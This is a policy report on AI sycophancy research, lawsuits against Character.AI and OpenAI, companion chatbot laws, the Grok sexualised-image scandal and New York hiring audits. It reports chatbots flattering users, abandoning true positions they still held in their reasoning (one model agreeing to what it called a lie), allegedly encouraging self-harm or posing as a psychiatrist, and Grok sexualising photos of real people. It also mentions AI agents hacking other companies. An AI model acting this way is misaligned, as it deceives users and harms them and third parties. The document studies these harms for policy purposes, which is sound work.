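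*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of flattery affects people's judgement. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that endorsed their conduct or one that did not.

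People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 25 per cent. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower, a drop of about 10 per cent. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people read a scenario and a single reply. In those experiments, people's ratings of how right they were rose by 62 and 43 per cent, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28 and 21 per cent.

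Participants also preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it. If a company earns money from use, this preference adds to the gain that a legal sanction would have to outweigh.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do after one exchange about an ordinary dispute, not what they later did. The results are good evidence that sycophancy can distort everyday judgement, but they provide little evidence about suicide or delusions, which most of the lawsuits concern.

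### Which models give way

Across the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models sided with the writer on 51 per cent of Reddit posts where the forum's members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Two later comparisons cover newer systems.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who argues for a false belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the chatbot asserted the claim as its own unconditional view. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) put the same single questions, based on Reddit disputes, to consumer apps and to APIs, the interfaces that programmers use. They recorded whether a chatbot validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted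 the writer's framing, and whether it sided with both parties when each told the story.

In the table below, the three columns on giving in come from Tang and colleagues, and the two on sycophantic answers come from Klem and Peters. The companies have since released newer models.

| Company | Gave in on false claims within 5 turns | Gave in on false claims within 25 turns | Gave in on stereotypes within 25 turns | Sycophantic answers in the app | Sycophantic answers through the API |
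|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 65% | 20% | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Anthropic | 42% | 74% | 21% | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Google | 51% | 97% | 62% | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 50% | 92% | 55% | 60.5% | 68.3% |

OpenAI's model resisted the stubborn user best, but its app gave the most sycophantic answers about personal disputes. Google's results were the reverse. The two teams tested different models from each company, which may partly explain this, but Klem and Peters point to earlier benchmarks that also ranked the same models in opposite orders. Anyone who calls one chatbot less sycophantic than another has to say which behaviour they mean.

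The figures on false claims include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions that the models got wrong from the start. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, although a human checker agreed with its verdicts in 88 per cent of a sample. Few real users would argue as persistently as the simulated user.

Tang and colleagues also looked at models whose intermediate reasoning they could read. In 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one run, DeepSeek's model finally agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, after writing in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Giving the models better facts would not have helped in such cases, so the remedy has to be a change in what training rewards.

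### From the Setzer case to the state suits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, its financial backer, that October. According to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*, she alleged that the characters had drawn her son into emotional and sexual exchanges, and that the companies had released an untested product knowing it was likely to be dangerous. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protects speech even when it allegedly leads to suicide.

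In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The ruling did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and those of several other families, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

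In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Pennsylvania sued the company in May, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number. Neither state has proved its allegations.

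Families filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. The next month, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, also wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, liable.

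On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that this led it to reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm and violence (Geo News, 2026). No court has found these allegations to be true. An OpenAI spokesperson said that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*).

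### What the plaintiffs must prove

These suits rely on three legal theories, whose details differ from state to state. Under one, Florida and the families argue that the chatbot is a defective product. In many states, the plaintiff must then identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable danger, and show that its absence caused the injury. Someone harmed during the few days of the April 2025 update can easily point to an alternative, the earlier and less sycophantic version that OpenAI restored. For other versions, plaintiffs will need experts to show that different training would have produced a safer chatbot.

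Causation is harder to prove, because somebody who dies by suicide has usually been under several pressures at once, and a defendant will point to the others. An experiment can show that sycophancy makes people more certain of themselves on average, but a jury has to decide whether it caused one particular person's death.

A claim of deception avoids much of this difficulty, which may be why all eight states sued under their consumer protection laws. A state generally has to show that the company said or omitted something likely to mislead ordinary consumers about a matter they care about. It usually does not have to show that a particular user was harmed. But the company can cure a deception by changing what it tells people. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers, it could comply without changing the reward signals used to train the model.

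Arizona's complaint addresses the cause more directly. The state accuses OpenAI of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms its safety guardrails, according to a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). In its account of the update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI admitted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which supports the general mechanism. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI wanted compulsive use among minors, but an admission about one update does not establish that.

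Public nuisance is the boldest of the three theories. The states must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right that belongs to the general public, such as public health or safety. The doctrine developed from cases about blocked roads and polluted rivers, and states later used it against makers of tobacco and opioids. It is attractive because a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance, which could mean redesigning the chatbot. But courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it concluded that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI can also argue that millions of private conversations do not amount to interference with a public right.

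The free speech argument threatens all three. A court that treats a chatbot's answers as protected speech may still let a state punish false advertising, but it would be much more reluctant to let the state order a company to train a less agreeable model.

### Could a court enforce an order to align?

The states want civil penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal data that they say it collected unlawfully from minors. Another demand is that OpenAI develop no AI models capable of improving themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court would have much more trouble checking compliance with that demand than checking whether a company has deleted data or paid a fine.

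Kansas's complaint refers to AI agents that hacked into other companies, which helps explain why a case about chatbots and teenagers contains such a demand. But a court normally fits an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. Evidence that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT would not by itself justify restricting its research on self-improvement.

The wording is also a problem. "Human values" leaves open whose values count and what happens when they conflict. Even if the judge adopted Korinek and Balwit's suggestion and kept to points nearly everyone agrees on, somebody would have to list them. "Ensure" suggests a guarantee, and nobody can currently guarantee how a large model will behave in every situation. It is also unclear whether a model that can improve itself means only a system that rewrites itself without help, or any model that writes code for its successor.

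An injunction forbids conduct in advance, and a company that disobeys may be in contempt of court. American courts therefore expect an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so that the defendant can tell what it may and may not do. OpenAI could not tell this from the words "aligned with human values". The states could answer that courts apply vague standards every day, as when juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care or family courts decide what is in a child's best interests. But a jury applies reasonable care to a particular accident after it has happened, usually to decide who pays.

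A judge could make the demand workable by turning it into a procedure. The order might name particular tests, set a pass mark, and appoint an independent expert to check the results before OpenAI trained or released a model. Or it might hold OpenAI to its own published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, which already discourage sycophancy. The court would then decide whether the company does what it tells the public it does, a familiar question in deception cases. The first kind of order would come close to a licensing system run by a judge, with no statute to define the criteria and no agency staff to apply them. Under either order, passing the chosen tests would not establish that a model was aligned with human values.

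### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing and staff (CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). People outside the company cannot tell how much the lawsuits contributed to its financial trouble.

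Liability had already changed the product somewhat. In November 2025, after the families sued and regulators started asking questions, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The change affected who could use the chatbots, but not how the company trained them.

In early December the company announced two sales. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, had won the auction for the app. Including other forms of payment, its bid was worth about $32 million. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The cash from both sales totals $44.7 million, which would cover between 45 and 89 per cent of the estimated liabilities if all of it went to creditors. In October, CNA still described the settlements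 with five families as preliminary, so the families may have to seek payment alongside the other creditors. Google, which they also sued, is not short of money, so it can matter a lot to victims whether they can also sue a wealthy partner.

Bankruptcy also limits what the states can do. They can generally continue a case that enforces consumer protection law, but they cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. Buyers usually acquire a bankrupt company's assets free of old claims. If the judge approves the sale on those terms, the new owner of the app and its models will not owe penalties for past conduct. Abigail Ryan, a lawyer for the states, told the court at the first hearing that the states did not want to see the same conduct "start over with a new purchaser".

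The fiercest dispute has been about users' conversations. The sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. On 20 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the contract did not require the buyer to respect Character.AI's privacy policy or users' deletion requests, and that it allowed the buyer to resell the data. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the lead bid.

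Both sides can cite the company's privacy policy, in which Character.AI promised that it did not sell personal information for money but warned that it might disclose chats in connection with a sale of the business. When a sale would break a privacy promise, American bankruptcy law calls for an independent consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge, who may approve the sale if nobody shows that it violates other laws. Townhall's *Data Privacy Nightmare* (2026) notes that the court had appointed an ombudsman.

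Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says the information has to move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and chat histories. It also announced that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs, a concession to which the states' objection probably contributed. But the company counts minors by the age they declared, so the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still go to the buyer. As of 4 December, no judge had approved the sale. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates.

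The threat of damages came too late to make Character.AI careful, and the company's collapse did not take the product off the market. Rules set in advance have an advantage here because they apply to whoever runs the app next. Legislatures could also require companies to carry insurance before they offer companion chatbots to the public, as most American states require of drivers. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect the product before anyone was hurt.

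### What the companion laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users to crisis services. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. China's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that covered emotional dependence as well as immediate danger. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques in all AI systems since February 2025, though the Act has no chapter on companion chatbots.

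| Rule | Notices and crisis protocols | Limits on how the system works | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial; suicide protocol; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Measures against sexual material for known minors | Injured users, who can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual loss if greater |
| New York | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | None | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
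| China (draft of December 2025) | Reminder after two hours; staff take over when a user speaks of suicide | Providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None in this article | Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Public authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |

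The two American laws do not regulate the training objective. A company could reward its model for every extra minute of conversation and still comply, provided that it displayed the notices and ran the protocol. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validation of a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, which is almost a definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on such products for minors.

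The Chinese draft did address providers' aims. But a ban on designing for addiction depends on evidence of those aims, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. A provider could truthfully say that it had only wanted satisfied users.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is better on this point, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulation in training, for example from human feedback, without anyone intending it. But the article applies only when the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Everyday flattery probably falls below this threshold, even when it reaches millions of people. The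 change that Cheng and colleagues measured, half a point less willingness to make amends, would hardly qualify. A suicide would count as significant harm, but the authority would have to show that the system caused it, which is also the difficulty for the American plaintiffs.

Some direct evidence suggests that notices telling people they are talking to an AI do little to counter sycophancy. In one experiment with written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice worse, but a sycophantic reply affected their judgement just as much. Another experiment compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one and found no difference in the effect on participants' judgement, which gives reason to doubt that rules about how human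 a chatbot seems will do much about sycophancy. But a single reply to a made-up scenario is a poor model of a relationship that lasts for months, so a notice may still help a lonely teenager who has begun to believe that a character is real.

Crisis protocols have the narrower purpose of getting a person in danger to someone who can help, and they might do that even if the chatbot remained sycophantic the rest of the time. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting it. They also will not show whether the users called for help.

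A rule about sycophancy itself would require a way to measure it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release, which would not depend on what the company intended. The results would depend on the length of the test conversations and on whether the audit used the API or the app. A five-turn audit would have found no case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra endorsing a stereotype, but the model did so in 20 of 100 conversations when Tang and colleagues continued to 25 turns. An audit through the API would have missed much of the sycophancy that Klem and Peters found in the ChatGPT app, and would have overstated DeepSeek's.

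The regulator would also have to choose a pass mark. Klem and Peters counted some behavior as sycophancy that may be ordinary tact, such as acknowledging that a jealous husband's feelings are natural, and they warn against treating a Reddit forum's verdicts as moral truth. It would be easier to start with their test of whether a chatbot sides with both people in the same quarrel, because no single set of values would approve of both answers.

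## Sexualised images made by Grok: harm to people who never used the system

The people harmed by feeds and chatbots are mostly their own users. Around New Year 2026, however, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Grok did what the users asked. The people in the photographs had no part in the exchange, and some probably still do not know about it. They were stakeholders but not principals because, like the child in Nyrup's example, they had delegated nothing to anyone.

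### Millions of images in eleven days

On 29 December 2025, a new feature on X let users alter photographs of real people with a short written request. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes the surge in sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) that followed.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had produced by 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. If the sample was random, sampling error alone means the figure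 for children could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days, or 41 per cent, were sexualised images of women.

Neither estimate establishes how many of the images were illegal. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests and could not tell who had consented. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is neither a minimum nor a legal classification. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different category, finding people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of some 20,000 images. Of those people, 81 per cent appeared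 to be women. Minimal attire is not nudity, and the difference matters a good deal in law.

X at first put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot). On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying users, who could still make the images, while Grok's separate website continued to produce them for free (Futurism). On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public (Holyrood). Even after X removed a post, the image could remain online (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

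X announced this restriction only 16 days after the launch, which suggests that xAI lacked the will to prevent the images more than the means. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was a failure of social alignment, because making Grok better at interpreting its users' wishes would not have helped the women in the photographs.

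### Who acted, and under what law

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Legal power | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Indonesia's ministerial rules for online services; Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked Grok | Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation of X | Ofcom was still issuing updates on it in October |
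| 14–16 January | California's attorney general | State law on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Opened an investigation, then sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop | X had announced its restrictions two days before the letter |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | Opened proceedings against X | No decision by 3 December |
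| 19 May | US Federal Trade Commission | Take It Down Act | Gained power to enforce a 48-hour removal duty | The duty covers platforms generally, not only X |
| 2 December | EU AI Office and national authorities | AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Ban on systems for such images began to apply | The Commission's guidelines were still a draft |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted first because their officials could order internet providers to block a service without completing a long investigation. But a block also prevents every lawful use of the chatbot, and a government can use the same power to block a service it merely dislikes.

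Ofcom's procedure has more safeguards and takes longer. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) sets out the steps. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's response before making a final decision. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to withdraw from the site. Ofcom (2026) published its latest update on the case in October, nine months after opening it. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot.

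The Commission's case depends on whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Digital Services Act requires a special report before a platform introduces a function with a critical impact on its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X was required to include it. If the Commission accepts the omission, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a new AI feature by leaving it out of its reports.

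### Publishing an image and supplying the tool

Before 2026, the law in most places dealt with the person who published such an image, and sometimes with the platform that hosted it. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a nude or sexually explicit image of someone without consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. But that person has to find the image first, and others may have copied it by then.

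In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake was already a crime when the Grok images appeared. Parliament had also approved an offence of creating or requesting one, but the government did not bring it into force until February 2026. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such images. Otherwise, EU law had treated deepfakes indirectly, as matters of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026).

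Under these rules, xAI could say that the user had committed the offence, as X in effect did in its first statement. The argument is weaker for Grok than for a photo editor, because Grok's own account posted the results. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but courts have not settled whether that protection covers images a company's own model produces. Lawsuits cited by Vergnolle allege that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out standard safeguards.

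Britain had already planned to act against suppliers. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* describes a December 2025 government plan to outlaw creating and distributing "nudification" tools, which make clothed people appear naked. A law against tools made for that purpose would not cover a general chatbot that can do the same thing.

### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

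According to the regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, a provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such material, or if it offers a system for another purpose from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without reasonable and adequate safeguards. Grok would have fallen into the second category in January. The outcome was clearly foreseeable after the first few days, and X soon showed that it could restrict the feature.

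The ban also applies to deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, but only if their purpose is to make prohibited material. The AI Act generally exempts purely personal, non-professional use, so a man who makes such an image of a neighbour at home is more likely to fall under criminal law than the AI Act.

The recitals list safeguards a provider could use: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The provider can choose which to combine, but its measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output, taking account of foreseeable attempts to bypass them. If people still bypass them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. A system intended for consensual sexual images needs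 a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

It is not yet settled how much reduction is sufficient. A filter that blocked 99 per cent of the images of children in CCDH's estimate would still have let about 230 through in eleven days. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The maximum fines are the same as for Article 5's ban on manipulative techniques, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court.

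The larger problem is that the ban leaves out many of the images that caused the outcry. It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts and no sexually explicit activity. An ordinary edit that puts an adult in a bikini therefore falls outside the ban. The same edit of a child may too, because the EU definition of child sexual abuse material centres on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs. X's promise of 14 January was broader in this respect because it covered revealing clothing, but X can withdraw it at any time.

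The Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, and the regulation has it start with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. This also weakens enforcement when a platform leaves a system out, as X did with Grok. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, so the omission would not protect X from a penalty, but it could delay the discovery of a problem.

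### Why governments moved faster than over feeds or hiring

The ban took effect eleven months after the editing feature appeared, whereas the Commission took almost 33 months to accuse TikTok over its rabbit holes. This compares a new law with a legal case, however. The Commission's case against X had produced no decision after ten months, so enforcement was not quick there either. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules.

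One explanation for the fast legislation is that the harm is relatively easy to define, because an official can judge a single image. A single dieting video may be harmless, and bias in hiring software usually shows up only across many applicants. Defining the harm still took work, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented, and legislators needed a very long recital to separate prohibited images from medical scans, art and clothes-fitting apps. They made the definition workable partly by leaving out the bikini edits.

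The victims were also identifiable, and some were politicians. Engadget mentions Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics recognised over 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political. Legislators could imagine themselves in the same position. Yet Sewell Setzer was identifiable too, and the companion chatbot laws passed after his death did not regulate how chatbots are trained.

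The best of the usual explanations is that almost nobody defends the conduct. When Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship, he was attacking the regulator, not defending the images. In January, members of the European Parliament from the conservatives to The Left signed a call for a ban (Sumsub, 2026). X could also give up the feature and keep its business. In terms of the deterrence condition, X gained little from the harmful design, whereas TikTok's ranking system is central to how it makes money.

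All of this had been true of nudification apps for years, however. They first became popular in 2017, according to Euronews, and the EU did not ban them then. Then, in the winter of 2025–26, millions of the images appeared publicly on a major platform. The Commission had also just proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill intended mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Legislators wanted to finish the bill before August 2026, when those duties would otherwise have begun, and they added the ban to it. Parliament's committees approved the whole package by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Statement's *EU crackdown on ‘nudify’ apps* (2026)). The lack of defenders explains why the ban met so little resistance, but the scandal and the pending bill better explain its timing.

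### Other tools and other countries

Grok is one of many tools for making sexualised images. Euronews reports that deepfake pornography apps have been downloaded more than 705 million times worldwide. Accounts on X advertise other such services, and Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked AlgorithmWatch's attempt to study them.

The AI Act applies to any provider that offers a system in the EU, wherever it is based, but an authority may struggle to identify a small foreign company or collect a fine from it. Such companies do sometimes withdraw. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that a British-based provider withdrew three nudification services after a warning from Australia's eSafety commissioner. The services had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The article also reports that Ofcom fined another provider,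 Itai Tech, £50,000, after the company had already made its site unavailable to British internet addresses. Ofcom imposed that fine because the site's age checks were inadequate to keep children away from pornography, not because it made sexual images of people without their consent. When a service withdraws from only one country, users in other countries can still upload photographs of people who live in the first.

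Regulators can put pressure on the businesses that such providers depend on, including app stores. An app removed from both main stores loses most of its casual users. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download one and run it on a private computer, where no store or platform controls the output. The developer also cannot fix copies that people already have. The EU regulation allows for this by judging corrective measures in light of how the provider released the system. Safeguards are also expected to withstand circumvention only where it takes no "significant technical modification". The original developer may therefore have complied even if a skilled user later removes the safeguards. The ban covers anyone who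 then offers the altered model to the public, but if the user keeps it private, the police may have no evidence until an image appears.

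## Hiring software: New York City's bias audits and California's private verifiers

A biased rejection by hiring software, unlike a sexualised image, is hard to recognise without other applicants' results. New York City has required employers to have those results compared since July 2023. California took a different approach in September 2026, enacting two laws on the private firms that check AI systems.

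Employers use hiring software to find people who would do a job well. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the software scores proxies such as the keywords in a résumé, the answers to a test or an applicant's resemblance to past recruits. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Ted wanted his résumé software to be free of racial bias, but an employer that buys similar software may never check for it, and applicants lack the data to check for themselves.

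### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.

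The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the city's rules let the employer refuse unless another law entitles the candidate to an accommodation.

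The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe $546,500, plus penalties for missing notices. If the employer had a 1 per cent chance of paying that sum, the expected penalty would be about $5,500, which may well be less than the cost of an audit.

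### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward after the tool assesses them. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The figures below come from an example in the city's rules, in which a tool screens résumés.

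| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

White men have the highest selection rate, so the ratio for Black men is 42.0 divided by 52.2, or 0.81. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the ratio for Native American women is below that. But there are only 17 of them, and if the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may exclude from the ratio calculations any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as this one does, but must still publish the group's numbers.

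Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although applicants could still sue under other laws.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not test validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. A good test of a necessary skill might have a ratio below 0.8 if one group has had fewer chances to learn that skill. The audit can therefore show that a proxy disadvantages a group, but not whether the proxy is a sensible measure of ability.

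The audits also omit age and disability. A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or everyone whose disability slowed them on a timed test, and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. Age would be easy to add, but disability is harder because many applicants prefer not to disclose it and different conditions affect the same test in different ways. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identify demographic coverage and data reliability as weaknesses of the law, though their company sells audit software and would benefit from broader audits.

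For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

Another problem, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), is that the city's example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers, which can hide bias in each. The invented figures below show how.

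| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 for women |
| Receptionist | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 for men |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 for both |

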